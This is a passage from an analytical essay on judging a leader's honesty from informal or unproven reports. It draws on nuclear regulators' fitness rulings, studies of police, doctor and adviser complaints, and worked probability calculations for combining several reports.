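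The staff's reading of the decision is fairer, but the group was right about the principle. In CLI-80-32 the commissioners had said that a false statement might justify refusal "perhaps even" if the applicant made it only with disregard for the truth. The NRC had also held in an earlier case that a statement could be a material false statement, and so a ground for revoking a licence, even if the company did not know it was false. Intention therefore affected how much a false statement counted against a company, but an unintentional one could still count.

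The same distinction helps with informal reports about a leader. If the chief executive of the chemical company believed that the plant inspection was complete, the plant manager's story would be poor evidence of dishonesty. It could still be good evidence that the chief executive tells the board things without checking them, and a second and third episode of the same kind would make the failure to check harder to excuse.

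The board was stricter about late accusations. After the hearings, the citizens' group accused a Houston executive of making a false sworn statement about improvements to the company's audits. The board declined to hold this against Houston because the group had not raised it while witnesses could still respond. Sinkin and colleagues objected that the evidence was clear enough on its own, but the record could not have included an explanation that nobody had asked for.

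### How much credit does a company get for putting things right?

After the investigation, Houston hired more experienced staff, and from late 1981 it replaced Brown & Root with two more experienced firms, Bechtel and Ebasco. The licensing board first considered whether Houston's record would disqualify it if the board ignored these changes, and then whether the changes gave enough assurance about the future.

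The citizens' group thought the second question was illegitimate, because if past conduct could be an "independent and sufficient" reason for refusal, nothing the company did afterwards should outweigh it. The group also argued that correcting a fault once the NRC has found it is the least a company can do, since refusing would be another violation. It quoted an earlier decision in which an appeal board compared a nuclear licence to a driving licence and reasoned that having police on the roads does not justify licensing a driver who offers no reasonable assurance of obeying the traffic laws.

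The NRC's appeal board sided with the licensing board in February 1985. Licensing requires predicting how a company will run a plant, so evidence that the company has changed is relevant. The NRC expects builders to make mistakes, since its rules require companies to report and correct serious ones. The commissioners had said that abdicating responsibility could justify refusing a license, not that it required refusal.

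This leniency had limits. The appeal board accepted that some defects, such as an intentional lack of candour, might justify refusing a licence without considering any attempt at reform. It also distinguished a case in which a radio station had lost its licence after a long history of violations, because there the regulator had found the station's remedies to be mere "window dressing".

The driving-licence argument is a good reason to give some repairs little weight. Honest and dishonest companies alike will usually fix a fault when a regulator is threatening to stop construction, so such a repair is little evidence either way about a company's honesty, though it may make the plant safer. Reporting and fixing a fault nobody else has found is much better evidence of a company's character. Reis and Pirfo stressed that Houston began correcting its faults well before the NRC finished its investigation,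 but the investigation had already started by then.

A report by the consultants Quadrex was a harder test of Houston's candour. Houston had commissioned the report to review Brown & Root's engineering, and Quadrex finished it in May 1981, the month the character hearings began. Houston told the licensing board about it on 28 September, four days after announcing that it was dismissing Brown & Root as designer. The board put off considering the report until a later round of hearings, and Reis and Pirfo acknowledged that the board's findings on honesty might change depending on how promptly Houston had handed it over. The appeal board approved the method of judging character without deciding whether Houston was fit. The NRC eventually licensed both reactors, which were running by 1989.

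### Cheating and false records at Three Mile Island

At South Texas the board found no deliberate lie. The NRC faced a harder case at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where Unit 2 partly melted down in March 1979. Unit 1 was undamaged, but the NRC kept it shut until the agency had considered, among other things, whether the managers were fit to run the reactor.

While Unit 1 stood idle, the NRC discovered that some of the unit's operators had cheated in their licence examinations in 1981. The issue was what their dishonesty showed about their employer. Reis and Pirfo describe how the licensing board looked at management's attitude to the cheating as part of its inquiry into "management integrity", which the appeal board later equated with character. Even a well-run plant can have a few dishonest operators, but their cheating is stronger evidence against its managers if the managers knew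 of it, ignored it or had made the examinations seem unimportant.

The falsified records were of leak tests at Unit 2 before the accident. Operators had to measure how fast cooling water was leaking from the reactor system and shut the reactor down if the leak was too large. Harold Hartman, a former control-room operator, told investigators after the accident that staff had manipulated the tests to get acceptable results. An employer can easily dismiss an informal report like his, from a former employee, as a grudge. In February 1984, Metropolitan Edison, the operating company, pleaded guilty to one criminal charge over the tests and did not contest six others.

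For much of that time the NRC had to decide how to handle a serious but still unproven allegation. In 1983 the appeal board reopened the record on the company's management integrity but declined to give a final judgment while the Justice Department was still investigating. The delay was easier to justify than it would be at most companies because the plant was already shut, whereas a company board that suspends judgment on a serving chief executive leaves that person in charge.

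In May 1985 the commissioners voted to allow the restart, and Unit 1 began operating again that October. By then its owners had put a new company, GPU Nuclear, in charge of running the plant and changed much of the management. A company can keep its licence by replacing the people who caused the doubt, whereas a chief executive has to show that he or she has changed.

### Judging the people inside the plant

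The rules on individuals, described here as they stood in 2025, are more detailed. Their wording may have changed since, because a May 2025 presidential order required the NRC to revise its regulations and issue final rules by November 2026.

The access rule, 10 CFR 73.56, requires a plant's owner to have high assurance that people with unescorted access are "trustworthy and reliable". The owner must verify each person's identity, check their employment, credit and criminal history, and have them psychologically assessed. To determine the person's character, the owner must ask referees, who may not be close relatives or members of the same household, about the person's reputation for trustworthiness and reliability. The owner also asks former employers why the person left and whether they would rehire them.

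A referee may describe a reputation based only on gossip, which a bank's regulatory reference need not include. The advantage of including it is that unresolved complaints are more likely to reach the next employer.

The checks continue after the person starts work. The owner must train staff to notice behaviour that could make a colleague a risk, and everyone with access has to report such concerns. Supervisors review each person annually, and people must report their own arrests and criminal charges. When someone reports a concern, a designated reviewing official reassesses the person it is about, and anyone who loses access as a result can ask for an impartial review. The system collects small observations that no one would make a formal complaint about. It also lets a resentful colleague report someone officially, so the fairness of a reassessment depends heavily on whether the reviewing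 official checks where the concern came from.

But the access rule is about what someone could do inside the plant or to its systems, including remotely. It covers a welder who enters unescorted. It may never apply to an executive who works at head office, has no control over those systems and visits only with an escort, although their decisions could do more harm than the welder's.

The deliberate-misconduct rule, 10 CFR 50.5, applies to executives. It forbids a licensee's employees, among others, from deliberately causing a violation of NRC requirements, or from giving the NRC or the licensee information they know is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC. The person must act knowingly, so neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough. The NRC can bar offenders from nuclear work for a period.

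The NRC is stricter with companies than with individuals. A false statement can endanger a company's licence even if nobody there knew it was false, but the employee who wrote it breaks the misconduct rule only if they knew. This division is reasonable, because a company has the resources to check its statements, and refusing it a licence protects the public without finding that anyone lied. However, it leaves a gap for senior managers who deliberately avoid learning whether a statement is false.

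### Japan's test of an operator's fitness

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority also had to judge a company's character when Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) applied to restart two reactors at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. TEPCO owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors had melted down in 2011. The authority considered whether TEPCO was fit to operate reactors at all, as well as whether these two were safe.

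In 2017 the authority accepted TEPCO's fitness based on commitments by its president, including a promise not to put profit ahead of safety. It later had TEPCO write the commitments into the plant's legally binding safety rules. A promise from a company under scrutiny is poor evidence of character, because an unfit company would make the same promise. But once the promise is binding, breaking it is a specific violation that the regulator can prove and act on.

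In 2020 an employee entered the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa control room with a colleague's identity card. TEPCO had also left faulty intruder detectors at the plant without adequate replacements. In April 2021 the authority prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel there, so the company could not start the reactors. The authority lifted the ban in December 2023, after more inspections and a new assessment of the company's fitness.

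On 5 January 2026 another utility, Chubu Electric, disclosed that it might have manipulated its estimates of the earthquake shaking that its Hamaoka plant had to withstand. The company had told the authority that it generated a set of twenty simulated earthquakes and used the one closest to the average. But staff appear to have chosen the simulation they wanted and then selected others that made it look average. The authority had begun asking questions after a tip-off in 2025. Within days of the disclosure it suspended its safety review of the plant, and then decided to inspect the company's offices.

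Even without proof, the tip-off was useful because the authority then knew where to look and could check the claim against the company's own calculations. Suspending the review was also proportionate, since the plant was not running and the authority could no longer rely on the figures it was reviewing.

### What each test misses

Under the nuclear test, a regulator can find fault with a company even when no single person has done anything bad enough to lose a job. At South Texas, the concerns were that the builder was under pressure, inspectors lacked support and managers did not know enough. A regulator that assessed only named individuals might have passed all of them. The access rule also covers reputation and everyday behaviour, which would rarely appear in a bank's regulatory reference.

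The banking test is better for judging the person at the top, because the regulator approves that person individually and can punish recklessness as well as deliberate deceit. Under the NRC's misconduct rule, Markos Markou would have had a good defence to the charge of giving his regulator inaccurate information if he had believed what he said.

If the chemical company ran a reactor, its chief executive could use the same defence against every report except the one about the faulty batch, because the chief executive had answered that warning and later denied receiving it. The misconduct rule would still apply only if the denial had misled the company or the NRC about something that mattered to nuclear safety. The NRC could also ask why the company's senior managers kept getting such things wrong, and refuse the company a licence if the answer was bad enough.

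## How well do informal reports predict serious misconduct?

The nuclear access rule requires people in a plant to report worrying behaviour by colleagues, on the assumption that such reports help predict what someone will do next. Researchers have tested that assumption mainly on police officers, doctors and financial advisers, because records exist on thousands of them doing similar work. Those who attract far more reports than their peers are often several times as likely to be involved in serious misconduct later, but most of them still won't be. There are too few chief executives, and reports about them are too private, for a test on the same scale.

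### Complaints against the Chicago police

*Good Cop, Bad Cop* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2019) compared more than 50,000 civilian allegations against Chicago police officers with later civil rights lawsuits. Investigators had substantiated only 2.4% of the allegations, so anyone who considered just those would have ignored nearly all the reports.

A raw count of allegations can mislead. Officers in rough districts have more hostile encounters, and the yearly average per officer ranged from 0.17 allegations in one district to 0.62 in another. The average officer also received only about one allegation every three years, so a blameless officer could collect two or three through bad luck.

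To deal with the differences between districts, the researchers estimated how many allegations an officer of the same age and experience would receive in the same district during the same six months. They subtracted this from the number the officer actually received. To deal with luck, they then pulled the result towards the average:

score = (actual allegations − expected allegations) × reliability

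Reliability is the share of the variation in these differences that comes from lasting differences between officers. Suppose an officer receives 0.4 more allegations per half-year than expected. If half the variation is luck, the reliability is 0.5 and the officer's score is 0.2. If nearly all of it is luck, the score is close to zero, however high the raw count is. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage.

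Rozema and Schanzenbach calculated the scores from allegations made between 2002 and 2008, then looked at lawsuits from 2009 to 2014. Among the 80% of officers with the lowest scores, the score had no relation to lawsuits, so officers with a moderate number of allegations were no more likely to be sued than those with none. But the 1% with the highest scores, about 120 officers, had almost five times the usual number of payouts and over four times the usual damages. Lawyers could not have caused this by picking out officers with long records, because the allegations weren't public until 2015.

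The researchers had two good answers to the objection, made by police unions and some criminologists, that hard-working officers attract complaints, much as a chief executive does by shutting an unsafe production line. When officers moved to a new district, they kept receiving allegations at almost exactly the rate that their scores from other periods predicted. Diligence at work also does not explain why officers with high scores attracted more reports from supervisors and more reports about off-duty conduct, including drunk driving and domestic violence.

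Chicago also required complainants to swear to their account, with a warning about the penalties for perjury. About 55% of allegations lapsed because the complainant did not swear to them. These unsworn allegations predicted lawsuits as well as the sworn ones did. The comparison covers fewer years than the main study and is less precise, but it does not support the idea that people who refuse to swear are usually lying. So a board should not discard a report merely because its author won't sign a statement.

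Some of the 97.6% of complaints that were not sustained may still have been true. Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP* collects abstracts from studies that used Chicago complaint data. One study found that Black and Hispanic complainants were much less likely to have their allegations sustained. Another found that Black officers received allegations at about the same rate as white officers but were more likely to have them sustained, even after the researcher controlled for many other factors. An investigator's finding may be better evidence than an untested complaint, but it can also reflect who complained and who was accused.

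### Most of the people flagged do not offend

Before he shot Laquan McDonald in 2014, the Chicago officer Jason Van Dyke had received twenty civilian allegations in five years. His score put him in the worst 3% of the force, a group of about 360 among roughly 12,000 officers. The department had no way of knowing which of them would commit murder, although Van Dyke's record looks in hindsight like a warning it should have acted on.

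In *Predicting Police Misconduct* (2024), Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig trained a machine-learning model on the records of Chicago officers from 2010 to 2018 to predict whether investigators would later sustain a complaint about an officer's conduct on duty. Of the 1% of officers the model ranked as riskiest, 12.3% had such a complaint within two years. That was 6.7 times the average rate, but nearly 88% of the group had none. Some of them may have misbehaved without being caught, but a department that dismissed the whole group would probably have dismissed many officers who were not going to commit serious misconduct.

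When the researchers gave the model only sustained complaints, it lost nearly half of its ability to predict misconduct. They also compared two simple ways of picking out the riskiest 7% of officers. Of the officers with any sustained complaint in the past five years, 3% went on to have another, while 5% of those with the most complaints, sustained or not, went on to have a sustained one. The researchers advise departments to "focus on patterns, not events", and they found the same thing in data from New York.

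Part of this result may simply reflect the number of complaints. If investigators sustain about 3% of complaints, someone who attracts thirty is more likely to have one sustained than someone who attracts three, even if both behave equally well. The link between allegations and large lawsuit payouts is harder to explain this way, since payouts usually require a serious injury or an outrageous act. The advice also doesn't mean that a board should prefer ten vague complaints to one good document. The letter about Jeffrey Epstein was the misconduct itself, while a sustained complaint about an officer's rudeness is only a clue to whether that officer will later hurt someone.

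Chalfin and Kaplan (2020), in *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated*, are more sceptical about the benefit of removing "bad apples". They ranked Chicago officers hired between 2000 and 2007 by the complaints each received in the first 18 months, then simulated replacing the worst 10% with officers from the middle of the ranking. Over the next ten years, this would have prevented only about 6% of use-of-force complaints. According to Freethink's *It's not enough to remove "bad apples" from police forces*, ranking officers on five years of complaints would have raised the figure to 16%.

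Chalfin and Kaplan also showed that chance can easily create an apparent pattern. Over five years, 2% of officers accounted for 26.2% of all complaints about force. Some concentration would be expected by chance, because there were only 2,566 of these complaints among 11,283 officers. When the researchers assigned the same number of complaints to officers at random, the 2% with the most complaints still accounted for 18.3%. Anyone who searches thousands of companies for chief executives with several complaints will likewise find some who have merely been unlucky.

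The two sets of findings are compatible because a few officers are much more dangerous than the rest, but there are so few of them that other officers cause most of the harm. Rozema and Schanzenbach estimated that replacing the worst 1% of officers would have saved Chicago over $6 million from 2009 to 2014. The city was paying out nearly $50 million a year, so the saving is about 2% of the total for those years.

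This is discouraging for a police chief who hopes to fix a whole force by removing people, but it matters much less to a board judging one chief executive. False alarms are a bigger concern for the board. Of the officers in the top 2% for force complaints early in their careers, only 17.7% were in the top 2% later, and more than half were outside the top fifth.

### What co-workers report about doctors

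Reports about a chief executive mostly come from colleagues, while police complaints mostly come from strangers. Hospitals are a closer comparison because staff can report each other through an electronic system. In *Association of Coworker Reports About Unprofessional Behavior by Surgeons With Surgical Complications* (2019), Cooper, Spain and colleagues studied 13,653 patients of 202 surgeons at two American teaching hospitals. They counted the reports co-workers had made about each surgeon in the three years before an operation, and checked whether the patient had a complication in the 30 days after it.

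| Reports about the surgeon | Patients with a complication | Difference from surgeons with no reports, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | |
| 1 to 3 | 12.6% | 14.3% higher |
| 4 or more | 14.1% | 11.9% higher |

In the middle column, risk rises with the number of reports, but surgeons with more reports also tended to have sicker patients. After the researchers adjusted for the patients' health and the type of operation, surgeons with four or more reports did no worse than those with one to three. The remaining association was barely statistically significant, and the researchers found no significant difference in deaths, repeat operations or readmissions. They also analysed patients individually, although many shared a surgeon, which can make a result look more certain than it is. The study is therefore weak evidence that surgeons with reports are riskier, and no evidence that,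 among those surgeons, risk increases with the number of reports.

The reported behaviour may also have caused some of the harm directly. Cooper and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams caring for a simulated newborn made worse diagnoses after a consultant was rude to them. People who expect a surgeon to shout at them may not mention that something is going wrong. Similarly, a chief executive who never lies can still leave a board misinformed by humiliating people who bring bad news.

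The type of behaviour reported matters too. In *Co-worker unprofessional behaviour and patient safety risks*, McMullan, Churruca and colleagues (2024) examined 1,310 reports from eight Australian hospitals. The people who made the reports thought the behaviour had put a patient at risk in 30.2% of cases. They thought so in about half of the reports about someone withholding information, but in fewer than three in ten of those about rude speech. The same person described the behaviour and judged the risk, so the study cannot show that patients came to harm. Still, the findings give a board reason to look first at any report that the chief executive withheld information, and to give less attention to complaints about tone.

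In *Physician Specialty Differences in Unprofessional Behaviors Observed and Reported by Coworkers*, Cooper, Hickson and colleagues (2024) followed 35,120 American physicians for up to five years. Co-workers reported 9.1% of them at least once, and 1.0% had a pattern of repeated reports. A proprietary formula that gives more weight to recent and severe reports determined which physicians had a pattern. Most reports concerned disrespectful communication or neglected responsibilities, and only 1.4% of physicians had a report about their integrity.

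Co-workers reported 13.8% of surgeons, compared with 5.6% of doctors who do not perform surgery or other procedures. Surgeons may behave worse, or they may work under more stress and in front of more people. A single report about a surgeon is fairly common, but a pattern is unusual. The study did not test whether the reports were true or whether they predicted harm, so the rarity of a pattern does not show that it is accurate.

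### Financial advisers who offend again

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, studied the records of about 1.2 million American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. They defined misconduct narrowly, counting only events such as regulatory offences, crimes and disputes resolved in the customer's favour, so the study mostly covers substantiated reports. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The gap remained when they compared advisers at the same firm, in the same place and at the same time.

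Past misconduct is therefore a good guide to relative risk. But only about 1% of advisers commit misconduct in a given year, so even at five times that rate, roughly 95% of past offenders would commit none that year. A customer loses nothing by choosing another adviser, but a board deciding whether to dismiss someone for an old offence has more to lose if it is wrong.

Egan and colleagues found that financial advisers were more than twice as likely to commit misconduct if they worked for a firm whose executives and officers had records of it. Bad leaders may corrupt their staff, or such firms may attract people who already cut corners. Advisers who lost their jobs after misconduct tended to move to firms that employed more advisers with misconduct records, which supports the second explanation.

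Brokers can also ask arbitrators to erase allegations from their public records, so researchers can test whether complaints still predict misconduct after an official has rejected them. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting Misconduct*, found that arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits. The brokers whose requests were granted were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, which suggests that some of the erased allegations had merit.

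An earlier version of *Deleting misconduct* reports that brokers whose requests failed were at even higher risk. So the arbitrators separated stronger allegations from weaker ones, but the weaker ones still had some predictive value. The researchers also used the random assignment of arbitrators to compare similar brokers, and found that those who had an allegation erased were more likely to reoffend than those who were refused. Keeping a complaint on file may therefore restrain the person it concerns as well as inform those who read it.

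### Executives' private conduct and corporate fraud

The best-known research on executives uses their legal records instead of their colleagues' reports. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, compared the private lives of chief executives and finance chiefs with later fraud and accounting errors at their companies. Executives with legal infractions were more likely to commit fraud. In a 2011 draft of the study, the probability of fraud was about 120% higher at companies whose chief executive had a legal record (Accounting Today, *Executives’ Off-the-Job Behavior Could Indicate Fraud*). Dey (2022), writing about this research, extends the link to insider trading and to offences as minor as traffic tickets.

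Davidson and colleagues also looked at spending on luxury goods, as a sign that an executive was not frugal. They found that it had no relation to whether executives committed fraud themselves, but that companies led by big spenders had looser controls, more fraud by other insiders and more accidental reporting errors. Luxury spending is therefore no evidence that an executive cheats, though it may be a reason to check the company's financial controls.

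These results count somewhat against Harman and Doris's view that conduct in one setting is a poor guide to conduct in another, since speeding and falsifying accounts have little in common except disregard for rules. But a small risk is still small after a 120% increase. If 2 in 100 chief executives with clean records committed fraud, between 4 and 5 in 100 of those with a legal record would do so. A board that rejected every candidate with a record would be wrong about roughly 95 in 100 of them.

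The study also has other limits. It can count only discovered frauds, and executives with legal records, or their companies, may differ from others in other ways. Most importantly, a speeding conviction is an official finding about a minor matter, while the reports in the chemical company's case are untested accounts of something much closer to the feared conduct. The research supports asking about an executive's legal history, but it gives no figure for how far to trust a colleague who says the executive lied.

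### Hotlines and gossip

Many companies have a hotline for reporting misconduct, and their own investigators decide which reports are substantiated. In recent years, NAVEX, which runs hotlines for other companies, has put its typical client's substantiation rate between 40% and 50%, and lower for anonymous reports than for named ones.

Company hotlines and the Chicago police complaint system have different standards of proof, and hotlines also receive many routine complaints that are easy to check, so the roughly twentyfold gap in their substantiation rates doesn't measure how honest the complainants are. The gap between named and anonymous reports also has more than one possible explanation. Some people may hide their names because they are making things up, but investigators also find it harder to ask an anonymous person follow-up questions, so a true report can go unsubstantiated because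 a detail is missing. Typical rates also cover complaints about staff at every level, so they may not apply to a chief executive, whose investigators may be less willing to substantiate a report about their own boss.

Gossip is harder to study because nobody keeps a register of it. Ralf Sommerfeld and colleagues tested it in the laboratory, using games in which students decided whether to give money to one another. In a 2007 experiment, gossip influenced the players even when they could see how the other person had behaved. Similarly, a board director who has read the minutes and then hears a colleague's version of the meeting may give that version too much weight.

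In 2008 the same group found that several pieces of gossip gave players a better picture of someone's behaviour than a single piece did, and that false gossip did little harm as long as it was in the minority. That supports collecting accounts from several people. But if one resentful executive persuades four others, false accounts may be in the majority, and hearing more of them will make the board more confident without informing it better. The players were also students in a game, with no careers to protect and no years of shared grievances.

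### How far this applies to a chief executive

The Chicago method starts with the number of complaints that a comparable officer would receive. It works because many of the thousands of officers do the same job in the same district. A chief executive has no colleague in the same job, and the heads of other companies face different staff, different decisions and different ways of complaining. Without an expected number, the chairman of the chemical company cannot calculate whether five reports are many or few.

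He can still make a rough comparison by asking how many similar complaints the previous chief executive attracted, whether the finance director and head of operations attract them too, and what happened at the chief executive's last company. Even a rough estimate is better than assuming that executives normally attract no complaints.

Publicity also makes the comparison harder. Chicago's allegations were secret while they accumulated, so a civilian who complained in 2006 could not have looked up what others had said in 2004. Reports about a well-known executive may appear in the press and prompt more reports. Some new witnesses will have stayed silent until they learned that they were not alone, while others will be reinterpreting an ordinary disagreement because of what they have read. A jump in reports after a critical article is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of reports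 made before it.

A leader's power over witnesses has the opposite effect, because some staff stay silent for fear of losing their jobs. A board should therefore not be reassured by the finding that police officers with few complaints are no riskier than officers with none. One report from a current employee with a good job to lose may deserve more attention than one complaint against a police officer.

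Reports about a chief executive are also less likely to be independent than reports about a police officer, because civilians stopped by the same officer in different years have usually never met. This is probably the most serious obstacle to applying the police research.

Hospitals and police departments can also act on weak predictions because they can start with a mild response. In the hospital programme, a colleague speaks privately to the doctor after a single report, and doctors with a pattern of reports see how they compare with their peers, so a false alarm leads only to an awkward conversation. Stoddard and colleagues likewise propose using predictions to decide which officers should get extra training. Even a finding of misconduct can be useful without a dismissal. Another study in the Invisible Institute collection found that Chicago officers behaved better after investigators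 sustained an allegation against them, and that moves to desk duty did not explain the improvement.

A board can also start with mild steps, such as checking the reports against documents or hearing from staff directly. These steps are justified even if the reports are more likely to be wrong than right, because they do little harm to an honest chief executive. Dismissal does far more harm, and a risk like the 12.3% among Chicago's most worrying officers is far too low to show that a particular leader has done, or will do, what the reports allege.

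## How should several unproven reports be combined?

Three unproven reports can make an unlikely accusation probable, or barely more likely than a single report would. Which happens depends mainly on whether the reports are independent and how many people were in a position to complain. A board will rarely have good figures for either, but a short calculation with rough figures shows which facts are worth finding out.

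### Multiplying the odds

Suppose that 5% of chief executives habitually deceive their boards. With no other evidence, the chairman of the chemical company should put the chance that his chief executive is one of them at 5%. Then the finance director, the lawyer and the former assistant each tell him about a different episode. Suppose each report has a likelihood ratio of 3, as it would if, say, 30 in 100 deceivers would draw such a report from a colleague in that position, compared with 10 in 100 honest executives.

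The sum is easiest in odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, or one deceiver for every nineteen honest executives. Each independent report multiplies the left-hand number by its likelihood ratio:

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

The odds are now 27 to 19, so the probability of deceit is 27 out of 46, or about 59%. With only one report it would have been 14%, and with two it would have been 32%.

Now suppose the lawyer and the assistant know only what the finance director told them over dinner. They would repeat his story whether or not it was true, so each of their reports has a likelihood ratio of 1. The chairman has still heard from three people, but the odds are 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%.

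Many real cases fall between these two. The lawyer may have an episode of her own, but the dinner may have led her to remember a muddle as a lie. The chairman must then judge how much her report adds to the finance director's. If her ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, and the assistant's does too, the three reports together raise the probability to 26%.

The result is sensitive to the chairman's guess at the ratio, because he uses it three times. With three independent reports, the probability of deceit is 30% if the ratio is 2 and 87% if it is 5. So he shouldn't take the 59% literally. He can conclude only that deceit has gone from unlikely to roughly as likely as not, which may or may not be enough to act on.

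Evidence in the leader's favour belongs in the same calculation. Suppose the minutes show the chief executive telling the board about a chemical spill before anyone had asked, and an honest executive is three times as likely as a deceiver to do that. The probability that the chief executive is a deceiver then falls from 59% to 32%. A good document can also outweigh several conversations. If the warning about the faulty batch, the chief executive's reply and the later denial are together 20 times as probable from a deceiver, they alone would raise the probability from 5% to 51%.

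### Tracing a common source

Independent reports need not be unrelated. If the chief executive is a deceiver, all three reports become more likely, which is why they count as evidence. The trouble comes from anything else that would make them arrive together, such as a dinner, a shared grievance, or a faulty spreadsheet that the chief executive read out in good faith to three different audiences. A chairman can look for such causes by asking:

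- What did each witness see or hear in person, and who told them the rest? He should follow every second-hand story back to a document or to someone who was there, and count those origins instead of the people who came to see him.
- When did the witness first write the story down or tell someone, and what had they already heard about the chief executive by then?
- Do the accounts share a mistake or an odd phrase? Two people who saw the same event will agree about much of it, but they are unlikely to get the same date wrong unless they got it from the same place.
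- Do the witnesses want the same thing, such as compensation for the same cancelled bonus?
- Could one innocent cause explain all the episodes?
- Did one person bring the witnesses forward, and whom else did that person ask?

If two reports have the same origin, the chairman should count them as one report rather than discard both. Witnesses who have talked to each other may still be telling the truth, and people who think a boss has deceived them naturally ask colleagues whether it has happened to them too. A report regains most of its value if the witness wrote an email or note about the events, or filed an account with an information escrow, before the conversation.

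If two witnesses to the same meeting agree, the chairman can be more confident about what the chief executive said there, but he still has only one episode. He should not multiply their ratios as if each had described a separate lie.

### How many people could have complained?

Suppose 1% of an honest leader's colleagues complain of deceit, compared with 3% of a dishonest leader's, and the board hears every complaint. Five complaints from 100 colleagues would be more than the three expected even for a dishonest leader, while five from 500 would be exactly the number expected for an honest one.

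The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare and independent events, puts figures on this. If the expected number of complaints is m, the chance of exactly k complaints is

mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1.

| | 100 colleagues | 500 colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints expected about an honest leader | 1 | 5 |
| Complaints expected about a dishonest leader | 3 | 15 |
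| Chance of exactly five if the leader is honest | 0.31% | 17.5% |
| Chance of exactly five if the leader is dishonest | 10.1% | 0.194% |
| What five complaints favour | Dishonesty, by about 33 to 1 | Honesty, by about 90 to 1 |

Each complaint still triples the odds of dishonesty, so five of them multiply the odds by 243. But each colleague who doesn't complain lowers the odds by about 2%, and these reductions compound. A chairman who initially put the probability of dishonesty at 5% would raise it to 93% if he counted only the complaints. If he also counted the colleagues who didn't complain, he would reach 63% with 100 colleagues in total and less than 0.1% with 500.

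Ratios as extreme as 90 to 1 are unreliable because they depend on guessed figures. If a dishonest leader draws complaints from 2% of colleagues instead of 3%, five complaints from 500 people favour honesty by less than 5 to 1, and five from 100 favour dishonesty by about 12 to 1. The formula also assumes that complaints are independent, but an honest leader who closes a plant may get twenty in a week.

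Sometimes the number of complaints shows that the assumptions are wrong. At a 3% complaint rate, the chance that five of the eight people on a management team would complain is about one in a million. If five did complain, the chairman should conclude that close colleagues complain far more often than that, or that these five have been talking to each other.

### Complaints that never arrive, and complaints someone went looking for

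Most boards do not hear every complaint. Suppose only one in five reaches the chairman, whether the leader is honest or not. With 500 colleagues, he should expect to hear one complaint about an honest leader and three about a dishonest one, so five complaints again favour dishonesty by 33 to 1. Five reports from 500 people can therefore favour either honesty or dishonesty, depending on how many others stayed silent out of fear or never found anyone to tell.

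A dishonest leader may also be better at stopping complaints. If half of the five complaints expected about an honest leader reach the board, but only a sixth of the fifteen expected about a dishonest one do, the chairman should expect to hear 2.5 in either case. He then can't use the number of complaints to judge whether the leader is honest, and has to rely on what is in them. He can get a better count by having someone outside the chief executive's control ask twenty randomly chosen current and former colleagues the same neutral question.

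A search for faults creates the opposite problem. Suppose a hostile director questions all 500 colleagues and brings the chairman three stories of deceit. An honest leader would have an 88% chance of having at least three complainants among 500 people, and a dishonest leader would be almost certain to. The three stories therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 and raise the chairman's estimate of the probability that the leader is dishonest from 5% to less than 6%, whereas three independent, unsolicited reports raised it to 59%.

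With that many people to ask, the director could probably find three bad stories about anyone without exaggerating. So the chairman should find out how many people the director approached and what the others said. Three complaints from six people would be far stronger evidence than three from 500. The contents matter too, because a wide search will find misunderstandings about almost any leader, but it will seldom find a letter that the leader's own emails contradict.

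### Almost certainly guilty of something

The calculations so far concern what kind of person the leader is. Lawyers have argued about the related problem of whether to punish someone who has almost certainly committed some offence when nobody can tell which one.

Suppose a person faces two allegations, each 80% likely to be true, and the standard of proof is 90%. If the allegations are independent, the chance that both are false is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so the chance that at least one is true is 96%. A court that considers each allegation separately must acquit. The example comes from Pei and Strulovici's *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020), which points out that the same court could convict someone who faced a single allegation that was 91% likely to be true.

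Harel and Porat's *Aggregating Probabilities Across Cases*, a 2009 law article, argues that courts should sometimes convict a defendant facing several charges even when no single charge meets the standard of proof. In its example, a defendant is charged with pickpocketing and an unrelated rape. The defendant is 90% likely to have committed each offence, and the standard is 95%, but the chance of at least one offence is 99%. Harel and Porat would convict the defendant of one unspecified offence and impose the penalty for the less serious of the two. In an earlier draft, *Aggregating Probabilities across Offences in Criminal Law* (Harel and Porat, 2008), the defendant faces four charges at 90% each, and the chance that the defendant committed none of the offences is 0.01%.

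Harel and Porat think that aggregating would, under the right conditions, deter more crime, make enforcement cheaper and reduce mistaken verdicts. They want strict conditions to stop prosecutors from bringing many weak charges. They also point out that aggregation can reduce convictions. If two charges each just reach a 95% probability of guilt, a court today would convict on both, although the chance that the defendant committed both crimes is only about 90%.

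Courts sometimes combine unproven allegations. *Aggregation and Law* (Porat and Posner, 2012) gives the example of a parked car that rolls downhill and hits someone. A court will commonly find the driver at fault without deciding whether the driver forgot to set the brake, leave the car in gear or angle the wheels. But if a claimant brings two separate civil claims, each 40% likely to be valid, the court will reject both, even though there is a 64% chance that at least one is valid.

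Porat and Posner call this factual aggregation, and distinguish it from normative aggregation, in which the facts are certain but no single act is bad enough to justify a remedy. A board should make the same distinction. The European banking guidelines' provision on minor incidents covers normative aggregation, so it doesn't let a bank add up incidents that may never have happened.

The case for combining reports is stronger outside the courts. Porat and Posner describe an argument by Frederick Schauer and Richard Zeckhauser that a school could reasonably dismiss a teacher after several complaints of sexual harassment, even if no single complaint would justify dismissal. Schauer and Zeckhauser did not think the same reasoning should apply in criminal trials.

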